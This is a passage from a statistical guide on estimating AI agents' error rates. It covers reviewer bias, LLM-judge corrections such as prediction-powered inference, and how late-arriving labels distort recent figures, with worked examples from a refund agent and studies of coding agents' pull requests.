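The raw index is flat because B, a stricter reviewer, joined just as the agent's scores were improving. Between 9 May and 10 August, the adjusted index rose by 0.48 standard deviations, while B's arrival lowered the average by 0.34. Over the whole period, the smoothed index rose by 0.53. For critical failures, the adjustment makes the improvement smaller, since B flagged fewer of them. The adjusted trend in critical failures is also not statistically significant, partly because a straight line fits the data badly. The smoothed rate rose from 2.8% in March to 6.3% in May and fell to 2.5% by August.

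### What the adjustment assumes

The adjustment assumes that an interview's difficulty does not affect who reviews it and that each reviewer's severity stays the same. Zhang and Esposito checked the second assumption by calculating the gap between A and B in each of the nine batches the two reviewers shared. B's average was lower every time, by 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations. These gaps vary more than chance would explain (p = 0.015), so a constant gap is an approximation, though good enough for a trend over several months. A's unadjusted scores alone show a similar trend.

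Neither check would detect both reviewers becoming more lenient at the same time, so Zhang and Esposito had to assume this didn't happen. The shop's hidden known cases would reveal it.

Changes in the people interviewed are the most serious rival explanation. Between March and May, the share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% to 27%. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April but only 44% for jobs posted in August. If the newer candidates had better equipment or connections, for instance, the scores could rise without any change in the agent. The recordings don't identify the job or the candidate, so Zhang and Esposito couldn't adjust for this.

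They offer two reasons to doubt that a different group of candidates explains the whole improvement. First, scores rose mainly in areas where engineers had been working. For example, the share of interviews with a problem in the conversation's structure fell from 63% to 23%. Second, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. The second reason is weaker, because a different group of candidates could also change how many people have problems and complain about them. On the other hand, the largest jump in the index came around 1 June, seven weeks after the last release, and no logged change to the production system would explain it. The interviews almost certainly went better by August, but it is unclear how much of that improvement came from the agent.

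This jump also shows how quickly an evaluation can go out of date. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without new reviews, the firm could no longer rule out a change as large as the biggest one seen around a release. The estimate is rough because there were so few batches, and anything from 1 to 21 weeks fits the data.

Half of a batch's reviews were complete about 7 days after the interviews, but the last ones took several weeks. When Zhang and Esposito received the data, the newest batch, from 24 August, contained only 35 reviewed recordings, compared with 68 to 335 in the others. None had a critical failure, so the firm's own summary showed a rate of 0.0%. But a sample of 35 would contain no critical failures about 10% of the time even at the May peak rate of 6.3%, and about 41% of the time at August's 2.5%. Zhang and Esposito therefore left the batch out of their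 main trend estimates.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

Cases whose true outcome is known take a lot of work to collect. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a method that estimates reviewers' error rates from their labels alone, if several reviewers label the same cases. The method assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently of one another among cases that are failures, and likewise among cases that are not.

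With three reviewers, there are seven unknowns: the failure rate and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. Three reviewers can label a case in eight ways, and because the shares of these eight patterns add up to 100%, only seven of the shares are independent, which is just enough to estimate the seven unknowns. Two reviewers give three independent shares for five unknowns, so the shop would need cases with known outcomes or further assumptions.

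The calculation starts by treating the majority label as correct and computing each reviewer's error rates on that basis. It uses those rates to work out the probability that each case is a failure, then recalculates the rates with these probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. Suppose they settle at a failure rate of 4%, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% for all three reviewers. If two of them label a case as wrong, the two possible explanations have these probabilities:

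failure: 0.04 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.00512

success: 0.96 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.00228

The probability that the case is a failure is therefore 0.00512 ÷ 0.00740, or 69%. It would be 99% with three "wrong" labels and 3% with one. A solution with the meanings of "wrong" and "correct" swapped throughout fits the data equally well, so somebody has to choose between the two. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) picks the one that agrees with the majority votes.

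The method gives wrong estimates when reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose 20 of the week's 40 wrong refunds involve a forged receipt that looks genuine to everyone, so reviewers flag these cases no more often than correct refunds. The reviewers catch 80% of the other 20. Their labels then look the same as they would if there were only 20 failures, so the method estimates a failure rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 80%, when the true values are 4% and about 43%. Adding more cases or reviewers would not help as long as the forgery fools every reviewer.

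Model judges often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. At that correlation, ten judges provide only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, because n judges with correlation r are equivalent to roughly n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. Using a different kind of model does not necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper type of judge built specifically for such decisions.

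In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the Dawid-Skene method gave the correct label in 70.7% of cases on one dataset, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On another dataset, it did slightly better than the majority vote, at 89.5% compared with 88.7%. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. The shop's known cases could serve as this set, provided they include some that every reviewer originally passed.

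### Model judges and their versions

A model judge also has its own sensitivity and specificity, so the same correction applies to its labels. But the correction can't recover failures that don't affect the reported rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the automated quality check of a deployed food-ordering agent with a full human review of 100 test conversations. The humans confirmed 23 defects, while the check reported none. When the observed rate is zero, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is zero or negative, however many failures there are.

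In 125 of 220 conversations, the model had in fact written a note about a suspected bug. Of these notes, 114 concerned the contents of the shopping cart or the customer's confirmation of the order. The scoring form had no category for either, and the model filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". No note could change the final verdict anyway, because it depended only on crashes and fixed checks. A company should therefore measure the sensitivity of the label that enters its statistics, after all such steps, instead of testing the model on its own. These conversations came from a program that favoured difficult situations, so the check might do better with ordinary customers.

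A new version of a judge is effectively a new reviewer, as Zhang and Esposito also point out. Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and the new version has 85% and 98%. With a true failure rate of 4%, the observed rate falls from 8.0% to 5.3% at the switch, though the agent hasn't changed. Correcting the new labels with the new version's error rates gives 4.0%, but using the old version's rates gives 0.4%, which makes it look as if failures have fallen tenfold.

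The remedy is the same as for Ana and Ben, but it takes less work because a program can give both versions the same cases. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that practical guides already recommend running a new judge on the existing human-labelled cases. The shop should do this before it retires the old version, because the supplier may later withdraw that version. A supplier can also change a model without changing its name, so the shop should rerun a fixed set of known cases every month and store the model version, instructions and settings with each label.

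As with the system label, a change in the agent can alter the judge's error rates. Suppose the old agent makes errors in 6% of cases and the new one in 4%, but the new agent's writing style lowers the judge's specificity from 95% to 92%.

| | True rate | Observed rate | Corrected with the old agent's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 6.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| New agent | 4.0% | 10.9% | 7.8% |

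Correcting both agents' results with the same error rates can make the better agent look worse. Fiedler found this in real data when comparing two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. One judge had a Youden's J of 0.38 on the first model's answers but only 0.09 on the second's. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the corrected results ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. In simulations with a weak judge, the shared correction could be worse than no correction.

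### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a judge with human reviews, and it doesn't require estimating sensitivity and specificity. The judge labels every case, and people review a random sample to measure how far off the judge's average is. Suppose the judge labels 80 of the week's 1,000 cases as wrong, and the shop's reviewers label a random 200 of the 1,000. We now treat the human labels as correct.

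| | Judge: wrong | Judge: not wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: wrong** | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| **Human: not wrong** | 11 | 181 | 192 |
| **Total** | 17 | 183 | 200 |

The estimate takes three steps.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the judge's labels over all cases | 80 ÷ 1,000 | 8.0% |
| Average the human-minus-judge difference in the sample | (8 − 17) ÷ 200 | −4.5 points |
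| Add the two | 8.0% − 4.5 points | 3.5% |

The human labels alone would give 8 in 200, or 4.0%. The new estimate is lower because the judge flagged 8.5% of the sample but only 8.0% of all cases, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many failures.

If the sample is random, this method gives the right answer on average, however bad the judge is. But it can be less precise than using the human labels alone. Here its 95% margin is about ±3.1 points, compared with ±2.4 without the judge. The judge and the humans disagree on 13 cases, more than the 8 failures the humans found, so the difference between their labels varies more than the human labels do.

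An improved version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all cases − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's labels. The best λ is the covariance between the human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels, which is 0.34 here. The estimate is then 4.0% + 0.34 × (8.0% − 8.5%), or 3.8%, with a margin of about ±2.1 points.

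### When a judge saves human reviews

The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human reviews that would be equally precise without a judge:

effective reviews = n ÷ (1 − ρ²(1 − n ÷ N))

Here n is the number of human reviews and N is the number of cases the judge labels. In the example, ρ² is 0.24, so the shop's 200 reviews, combined with the judge's labels, give an estimate about as precise as 247 reviews alone would. The next table shows how this changes for a judge with 80% sensitivity.

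| True failure rate | Judge's specificity | ρ² | 200 reviews are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 99% | 0.60 | 385 |
| 4% | 95% | 0.29 | 261 |
| 0.4% | 99% | 0.19 | 236 |
| 0.4% | 95% | 0.04 | 207 |

In Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 made a set of human labels as useful as a set about one and a half times as large, and a judge with a ρ² of 0.6 made it as useful as one more than twice as large. Arawjo considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. By that standard, the judges in the last two rows are too weak to use when failures are rare, even though one of them labels 99% of the successes correctly.

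The correction is needed even when the judge's labels correlate highly with human labels. Arawjo simulated comparisons between two equally good systems and tested for a difference using the judge's uncorrected yes-or-no labels. Even at a kappa of 0.81, the test could find a false difference 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each system and warns against using the same labels to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then fit those cases unusually well and the correction would be too small.

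Small samples create another problem because the shop must also estimate the weight λ. PPI++ is guaranteed to do at least as well as human labels alone only when samples are very large. For normally distributed scores, *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that it helps only if the correlation exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2), which is 0.19 with 30 human labels and 0.07 with 200. The weight is usually calculated from the same labels as the estimate, and on real data this also tended to produce intervals that were too narrow. The paper analyses a version that avoids this by calculating the weight from one half of the labels, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. The shop has particular reason to be careful because its weight is based on only six failures that both the judge and the humans found.

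Choi and colleagues tested how often a judge saves human labels with the Rogan-Gladen correction. Eight language models judged one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, which made 56 pairings. Even with unlimited judge labels and the best possible mix of known cases, only 6 of the 56 needed fewer human labels than a simple random sample, and none did on MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images. A judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as a random sample. By the same formula, the shop's judge, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, would need more than twice as many as a random sample. These results do not apply to PPI++, which uses the human labels to estimate the failure rate directly as well as to correct the judge.

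The shop can get a narrower margin with the same judge by using the judge's labels to stratify the sample. If people review all 80 cases that the judge flagged and a random 120 of the other 920, the margin is about ±1.4 points on average, compared with ±2.1 from PPI++ with the same 200 reviews. However, the reviewers would find only about one error among the 120 unflagged cases, so the shop should combine several weeks of data before it trusts the interval.

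## How late labels bias the figures for recent periods

Corrections for reviewer error only help with labels that exist, and many labels for recent weeks haven't arrived yet. Even a team whose reviewers never made a mistake would therefore report wrong error rates for those weeks. Whether the rates are too low or too high depends on how the team treats unlabelled cases.

### Counting unlabelled runs as successes

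Suppose a cohort contains N runs, and a share p of them will eventually turn out to be failures. By age a, the shop has recorded a share F(a) of those failures, so p·F(a)·N runs have the label "wrong". If the shop counts all the other runs as successes, it divides this number by N:

reported rate = p·F(a)

Completeness can't exceed 100%, so if the recorded failures are real, the reported failure rate is either right or too low. The table shows what the shop would see if it plotted its last five weeks on one as-of date, given how complete its refund data is.

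| Age of the cohort | Completeness | Reported if the true rate is always 4% | Reported if the newest week's true rate is 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 100% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 4 weeks | 95% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 3 weeks | 85% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 2 weeks | 70% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 1 week | 40% | 1.6% | 2.4% |

The error rate seems to have fallen by more than half, although the true rate has stayed at 4%. If the agent gets worse in the newest week and makes 60 errors instead of 40, the chart still falls, from 2.8% to 2.4%. The chart would turn upwards only if the newest week's true rate were above 7%. The shop will see the correct figure of 6.0% four weeks later, when that week has matured.

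The downward slope persists because the figures for older weeks rise as their labels arrive, while each week adds a new cohort with few labels to the end of the chart. A manager who looks only at the newest figure will see about 1.6% each time and may well mistake it for the agent's error rate.

### Counting only labelled runs

The shop could instead leave out the cases that have no label. The result then also depends on how quickly successes get theirs. Let F1 be the share of the cohort's failures that have a label so far, and F0 the share of its successes that do. Then:

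reported rate = p·F1 ÷ (p·F1 + (1 − p)·F0)

Suppose the true failure rate, p, is 4%, and 40% of the failures and 80% of the successes have labels. The reported failure rate is then 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.768), or 2.0%. If instead 80% of the failures and 40% of the successes have labels, the reported rate is 0.032 ÷ (0.032 + 0.384), or 7.7%.

The direction of the bias is easier to see from the odds, meaning the number of failures per success:

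reported odds = true odds × F1 ÷ F0

The true odds of failure here are 4 to 96. If successes are twice as likely as failures to have labels, the odds among labelled outcomes halve to 2 to 96. If failures are twice as likely as successes to have labels, the odds double to 8 to 96. The reported failure rate is therefore too low when failures get labels more slowly than successes, and too high when they get them faster. When both get labels at the same speed, the rate is right on average, and having few labels only makes it less precise.

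Late labels can make the error rate for refunds too low or too high. It is too low if the bank confirms good payments within days and auditors find bad ones weeks later. But under the shop's specification, silence can replace a bank confirmation only after 35 days, while a complaint can lead to the label "wrong" the next day. That is why the 316 cases labelled "correct" or "wrong" after one week gave an error rate of 5.1% instead of 4%.

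Pull requests show how large the bias can be. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 fixes for slow or wasteful code that six coding agents had submitted to open-source projects. Maintainers merged 57% of the fixes they had decided on. The median time to a merge was 1.2 hours, and the median time to a rejection was 24.3 hours. Within an hour, maintainers had made 49% of the merges but only 22% of the rejections. After a week, 6% of the merges and 26% of the rejections were still to come. We can use these figures to calculate what an analyst would have seen by checking every fix at the same age.

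| Time since the agent submitted the fix | Merged, as a share of decided fixes | Merged, as a share of all fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 75% | 28% |
| 1 week | 63% | 54% |
| All decisions made | 57% | 57% |

Leaving out the undecided fixes makes the merge rate too high, because rejections take longer than merges. Keeping them in the denominator makes it too low, because each undecided fix then counts as a failure, whereas the shop's error rate counts cases with no label yet as successes. Even the 57% figure leaves out fixes that were still open when the study ended, so the eventual merge rate will be somewhat lower if the slowest decisions are mostly rejections.

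### Averages, releases, alarms and rollouts

Averaging over several weeks reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If the shop handles 1,000 cases a week with a constant error rate of 4%, counts every case with no reported error as a success, and pools its last five weeks, it reports 3.1%. If the number of cases instead doubles every week, from 500 to 8,000, recent cases make up most of the total and the pooled rate is 2.4%. A company whose agent is becoming more popular can therefore report a falling average error rate even though the agent hasn't improved.

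Comparing a new release with an old one has the same flaw, since the new release's cases are always more recent. Suppose the shop replaced its agent two weeks ago and both versions make errors in 4% of cases. The recorded error rate averages 3.7% over the three older weeks and 2.2% over the two newer ones, so the new version seems to have cut errors by two fifths. It would look worse than the old one only if its true error rate were above 6.8%.

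An alarm with a fixed threshold goes off late. Suppose the shop wants a warning when any week's error rate exceeds 5%, and the true rate rises from 4% to 6% and stays there. The measured rate for the first bad week is 2.4% after one week, 4.2% after two and 5.1% after three, when the alarm finally goes off. By then the agent has made 180 errors, instead of the 120 it would have made at the old rate. If the shop counts only labelled cases and failures get their labels first, the alarm would instead go off every week for an agent that is working normally, because the measured rate would be the 7.7% calculated above.

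The worst mistakes probably happen in staged rollouts, where a company gives a new version a small share of the work and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the shop gives a new version 50 cases in the first week, 200 in the second and all 1,000 from the third week on. The new version's true error rate is 8%, and the shop will go back to the old version if the reported rate exceeds 4%. The table shows the average result when the shop counts cases with no reported error as successes.

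| At the end of | Cases handled so far | Wrong refunds so far | Recorded so far | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| week 1 | 50 | 4 | 1.6 | 3.2% |
| week 2 | 250 | 20 | 9.2 | 3.7% |
| week 3 | 1,250 | 100 | 46.6 | 3.7% |
| week 4 | 2,250 | 180 | 105.4 | 4.7% |

The new version passes three checks even though its error rate is twice the permitted limit. Labels for the early cases keep arriving, but each expansion adds so many recent cases that the reported rate barely changes. The reported rate rises above the limit only after the expansion has stopped, when the new version has made 180 errors, compared with the roughly 90 that the old version would have made.

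### Comparing cohorts at the same age

The shop can avoid much of this bias by comparing cohorts at the same age. To do so, it has to store the date each label was recorded, so that it can reconstruct what it knew about any past week after seven days.

| Age at which the shop reads the figure | A week with a true rate of 4% | A week with a true rate of 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 2 weeks | 2.8% | 4.2% |
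| 3 weeks | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| 5 weeks | 4.0% | 6.0% |

The early figures are still too low, but in every row the bad week's rate is one and a half times the normal week's. Completeness multiplies both rates, so it cancels out when we divide one by the other. F1 ÷ F0 cancels out in the same way when we compare the odds among labelled cases, if it is the same for both weeks.

An alarm can use a different threshold depending on how old the week's cases are. A final error rate of 5% corresponds to 2% after one week, or 20 recorded errors in 1,000 cases. An alarm that goes off above 20 errors would catch a week with a true rate of 6% about three times in four, two weeks earlier than the fixed threshold did. It would also go off in about one normal week in eight, because small counts vary a lot by chance. If the shop waited five weeks and used a threshold of 50 errors, it would catch nine bad weeks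 in ten and have a false alarm in about one normal week in twenty.

For a new release, the shop can run the old and new versions side by side and assign cases to them at random. On any date, the two groups of cases will then be equally old and have the same mix of customers and reviewers.

This assumes that labels arrive at the same speed in the cohorts being compared. Suppose the shop adds a complaint button to its emails, and the share of errors it finds within a week rises from 40% to 60%. The next week's figure at an age of one week is 2.4%, exactly what a rise in the true rate to 6% would have produced without the button. Slower labels can hide a real deterioration. If a new version of the agent tells customers to allow ten days for the money to arrive, the share of errors found within a week might drop to 27%. A true rate of 6% would then look like the usual 1.6%.

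The speed at which labels arrive can change a great deal within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 196,212 pull requests at a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose to about 66 hours through 2025, then fell in early 2026 as the company sent more code through automated review and approval. The share of merged requests with a comment from a human reviewer dropped from a peak of 48% to 21%. Reviewers had not become much faster, and the requests they commented on still took about 73 hours by the same measure, compared with 63 before the increase. An analyst who compared months by the share of requests merged within three days could have mistaken these changes for a fall and recovery in code quality.

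Outcomes can also take longer to arrive for one group in a comparison than for another. After the company set its target, requests it had labelled as AI-written took about 22% longer in total than other requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Both kinds were about equally likely to merge eventually. A merge rate measured after a day or two would therefore tend to make the AI-written code look less acceptable than it was.

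The early merge rate also depends on where a company tries a new version. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that differences between repositories accounted for about two fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to reach a decision, after adjusting for the agent and the features of the request and the repository. If a company tests a new coding agent in the repositories where decisions come fastest, the agent's early merge rate will be higher than that of an equally good agent tested elsewhere.

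Later readings can distinguish a change in how quickly errors are reported from a change in the error rate. With the complaint button, the figure starts at 2.4% and ends at 4.0%, whereas in a week with more errors it ends at 6.0%. An early reading also misses any new kind of error that is only found later. If a new version causes 20 extra errors a week and auditors don't find them until the fourth week, the figures for the first three weeks look normal.

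### Why the observed delay is too short

To decide how old a cohort must be before its figures are usable, the shop needs to know how long labels usually take to arrive. Calculating this from the delays of all recorded errors gives too short a delay, because the slowest labels for recent cases have not arrived yet.

Take the five weekly cohorts again, each with 40 wrong refunds. On the as-of date, the shop has recorded 156 of the 200.

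| Week in which the error came to light | Share of all 200 errors, in the end | Share of the 156 recorded so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 40% | 51% |
| 2nd | 30% | 31% |
| 3rd | 15% | 12% |
| 4th | 10% | 5% |
| 5th | 5% | 1% |

All five cohorts have been through a first week, but only one has been through a fifth, so errors found quickly are overrepresented. If the shop assumed that 51% of errors are found within one week and scaled up the newest week's 1.6% accordingly, it would get 3.1% instead of 4.0%. Growth makes the bias worse, because if the number of cases doubled every week, 68% of the recorded errors would have been found in their first week.

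The simplest remedy is to measure delays only in cohorts that have matured, but this misses any recent change in speed. Another is to include unresolved cases and count each as lasting at least as long as it has been open. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026), a study of the research software Galaxy, does this for open issues. But its average time to a decision on pull requests, 20.85 days, excludes the 1,394 of 49,770 requests that were still open.

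Russo shows how the error can distort a comparison of agents with humans. The agents' pull requests came from AIDev, a public dataset whose last recorded decision dates from 30 July 2025, less than four hours after the newest request. In June 2026, Russo retrieved human requests from the same months. Without an adjustment, a human request from June 2025 that took six months to be decided would have counted with its full delay, while an equally slow agent request from that month would have been missing from the decided requests, making the agents seem faster than they were. Russo therefore ignored everything that happened to the human requests after 30 July 2025. This makes the comparison fairer, although it still underestimates the delays of both groups.

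### Published figures on agents' pull requests

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) used the same 33,596 agent requests from AIDev. Maintainers had merged 71.5%, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open. As they decide the open requests, the merge rate across all requests can only rise from 71.5%, to at most 78.4%. Leaving out the open requests gives 76.8%, which would be right only if maintainers merged the open ones at the same rate. Merge rates for the last weeks would be the least reliable, because maintainers had seven months to decide on requests from December 2024 but less than 24 hours for those from the last day.

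The open requests also affect the ranking of the agents. Maintainers had merged 82.6% of the requests from OpenAI's Codex and 43.0% of those from GitHub's Copilot. But the median decision time was less than an hour for Codex's requests and 13 hours for Copilot's, and Copilot had a notably larger share still open. Some of the gap therefore comes from how quickly requests were decided. A real difference probably remains, because the gap also appears among closed requests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found that maintainers of the Python projects it studied merged 90% of Codex's closed requests and 69% of Copilot's.

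*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 797 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code between 24 February and 30 April 2025, and excluded the 54 that were still open. After matching the rest with human requests by the same developers, it reported merge rates of 83.8% for Claude Code and 91.0% for humans. If we apply the 83.8% to all 743 closed requests, the eventual rate for the 797 could be anywhere from 78%, if none of the open requests are merged, to 85%, if all of them are.

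Some of the human requests in that comparison date from as early as April 2024, so reviewers had longer to decide on them. If rejections were slower than merges here too, excluding open requests would inflate Claude Code's merge rate more than the humans', and the true gap would be wider than 7 points. The design allows for this bias but doesn't show whether it occurred.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also used only closed requests, and they acknowledge that open ones may differ in complexity or eventual outcome. In one of their examples, a request from Codex stayed open for about five weeks before the developer closed it without merging, while an earlier, simpler request in the same project was merged in about a day. If they had collected their data in the third of those five weeks, they would have counted only the merged one.

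Their finding about bugs is more clearly biased. They divided each project's period of agent activity into quarters and measured the share of merged requests that later caused a bug. That share fell significantly between the second and third quarters, and they suggest that better agents and more experienced reviewers may explain it. A program identifies these requests by finding commits that fix a bug and tracing the repaired lines back to the change that introduced them. A request can therefore count as faulty only after somebody has fixed the bug, and code from later quarters had less time for that to happen. This makes the later shares too low relative to the earlier ones.

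Late labels may not explain the whole fall. On their own, they would usually produce the largest drop in the newest quarter, but the share hardly changed between the third and fourth. The program's labels are also often wrong. In an earlier test, only 39% of the changes it flagged as introducing a bug had done so. The comparison between agents and humans is more trustworthy because the human requests came from the same projects and quarters, and there had been about as much time for their bugs to be found. Agents' code caused bugs slightly less often in that comparison, but the difference was statistically significant only in the fourth quarter, when its size was negligible.

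He and colleagues report that the company's revert rate stayed flat or declined slightly while AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests. Their revert rate is the share of a month's pull requests that are reverts, meaning that they undo an earlier change. It doesn't measure how many of the changes merged in a given month were later undone, so it is weaker evidence that quality held up than it might seem.

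The difference matters when output grows. Suppose developers merge 1,000 changes in March and 1,500 in April, and undo 2% of each month's changes exactly one month later. April then contains 20 reverts, or 1.3% of that month's changes, although the true revert rate is 2%. He and colleagues warn that rising volume dilutes the revert share. At their company, volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level by April 2026, or about 9% a month. The size of the resulting bias depends on how soon developers notice and undo bad changes. If they typically took a month, the measured rate would be about 8% below its true value, for example 1.8% instead of 2%. With a three-month delay it would be about 22% too low, and with a delay of a few days the bias would be negligible.

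In a related result, AI-written requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely than other requests to be reverts. A revert undoes earlier code, so this figure doesn't measure how often AI-written code was itself undone.

The paper's other test follows every request for the same length of time. The researchers checked whether the author of a merged change opened a bug fix in the same repository within 7 or 14 days. After AI-written changes, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a fix within a week, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that they were simply busier. The researchers estimated the remaining difference at 0.3 points after 7 days and 0.6 after 14, and neither was statistically significant. This is better evidence than the revert rate, though it misses bugs that take longer than two weeks to appear and doesn't show whether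 a fix concerned the change in question. The researchers conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, which their evidence supports.

### When the slowest labels are different

A delay is informative when the time a label takes to arrive is related to the outcome it records or to how serious the case is. Early labels are then not a random sample of all labels, so waiting for more changes the average as well as its precision.

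Merges, for example, tend to happen faster than rejections, and not only for agents' work. In the Galaxy study, merges took 9.51 days on average, while merges and rejections together averaged 20.85 days. Since there were about eight merges for every rejection, the rejections must have taken about 111 days on average.

Disputed cases are almost always labelled late, because someone else has to settle them. Ana and Ben disagreed on 40 of their 1,000 runs. Until a senior reviewer settles those, the shop has 960 labelled runs with 20 failures, an error rate of 2.1%. The reviewer then finds that 14 of the disputed runs were failures, and the rate rises to 3.4%. The 960 early labels were a poor guide to the disputed runs, 35% of which were failures.

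Easy cases can dominate early figures even without any dispute. In Russo's data, maintainers or bots merged 58% of the successful agent requests within six minutes, while those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. The first results would therefore consist mainly of changes that nobody had discussed.

Severity can also be related to delay. Suppose the 16 wrong refunds found in the first week are mostly small underpayments, with an average loss of $30, and the 24 found later are mostly overpayments, with an average loss of $130. The total loss is $3,600, but after one week the shop has recorded only $480. Dividing this by the 40% completeness gives $1,200, a third of the true loss, although the same correction gives the right number of errors (16 ÷ 0.4 = 40). Loss therefore needs its own completeness curve, which in this example starts at 13% at one week.

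In another shop, the errors reported early might instead be the expensive ones, because customers complain soonest about large amounts missing from their accounts. The shop can check by taking a mature cohort, grouping its labels by the week they arrived, and comparing the error rate, average loss and share of disputes in each group.

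## Estimating a recent period's final figure

The shop can also use the labels' arrival dates to estimate a young cohort's final error count. The simplest method measures how much older cohorts' error counts grew from one age to the next, then assumes that the newest cohort's count will grow in the same proportions.

### Projecting the newest week

The table shows the wrong refunds recorded for five weekly cohorts of 1,000 cases, all counted as of the same date. Each row follows one cohort as it ages, and empty cells are for ages the cohort has not reached yet.

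| Cohort | After 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 14 | 26 | 33 | 38 | 40 |
| Second | 19 | 31 | 35 | 38 | |
| Third | 15 | 27 | 34 | | |
| Fourth | 16 | 28 | | | |
| Newest | 16 | | | | |

The shop calculates a growth factor by taking all cohorts that have reached the later age and dividing their total recorded errors at that age by their total at the earlier age. Four cohorts are at least two weeks old. Together they had 64 recorded errors after one week and 112 after two, so the first factor is 112 ÷ 64, or 1.75.

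| Growth between | Cohorts used | Calculation | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| weeks 1 and 2 | 4 | 112 ÷ 64 = 28 ÷ 16 | 1.75 |
| weeks 2 and 3 | 3 | 102 ÷ 84 = 34 ÷ 28 | 1.21 |
| weeks 3 and 4 | 2 | 76 ÷ 68 = 38 ÷ 34 | 1.12 |
| weeks 4 and 5 | 1 | 40 ÷ 38 | 1.05 |

The four factors multiply to 40 ÷ 16, or 2.5. The newest cohort's 16 recorded errors therefore project to 40, an error rate of 4.0% instead of the 1.6% recorded so far.

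Each factor compares the same cohorts at two ages, so it doesn't matter that the newer cohorts have had less time for errors to be recorded. Using the delays of all recorded errors lacks this advantage and would have given 3.1%.

Insurers call this method the chain ladder and use it to estimate the cost of accidents that have already happened but for which claims are still coming in. *Distribution-free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (Mack, 1993) describes it as probably the most popular method for this purpose. Epidemiologists have the same problem during an outbreak, when reports of recent infections are still arriving. They estimate the current number of cases from the incomplete reports, which they call nowcasting, and often start from a similar table of cases by date of illness and date of report.

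The projection stops at the last age in the table. If audits after the fifth week usually find one more error for every 40 already found, the shop needs a further "tail factor" of 41 ÷ 40. Mack's later paper, *The Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, shows how to include such a factor when calculating the uncertainty.

### How far off the projection can be

The projection multiplies chance variation along with the count. If errors occur independently, a count that averages 16 has a standard deviation of about √16, or 4. Multiplying by 2.5 gives 10, so the projection is 40 ± 10 errors. A 95% interval runs from about 20 to 60 errors, so the agent's error rate could be from 2% to 6%.

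The ±10 describes how far the projection may be from the number of errors the agent would make in an average week at its underlying error rate. If the shop instead wants to know how far the projection may be from this cohort's final count, the range is smaller, about ±7.7, because the 16 errors already recorded are part of that count.

| Age | Recorded | Projected | Standard deviation around the average week | Around this cohort's final count |
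|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 16 | 40 | ±10.0 | ±7.7 |
| 2 weeks | 28 | 40 | ±7.6 | ±4.1 |
| 3 weeks | 34 | 40 | ±6.9 | ±2.7 |
| 4 weeks | 38 | 40 | ±6.5 | ±1.5 |
| 5 weeks | 40 | 40 | ±6.3 | 0 |

Even a mature cohort gives an imprecise estimate of the agent's underlying rate, because it contains only 40 errors. Waiting from the first week to the second removes more than half of the avoidable uncertainty in the first of the two columns.

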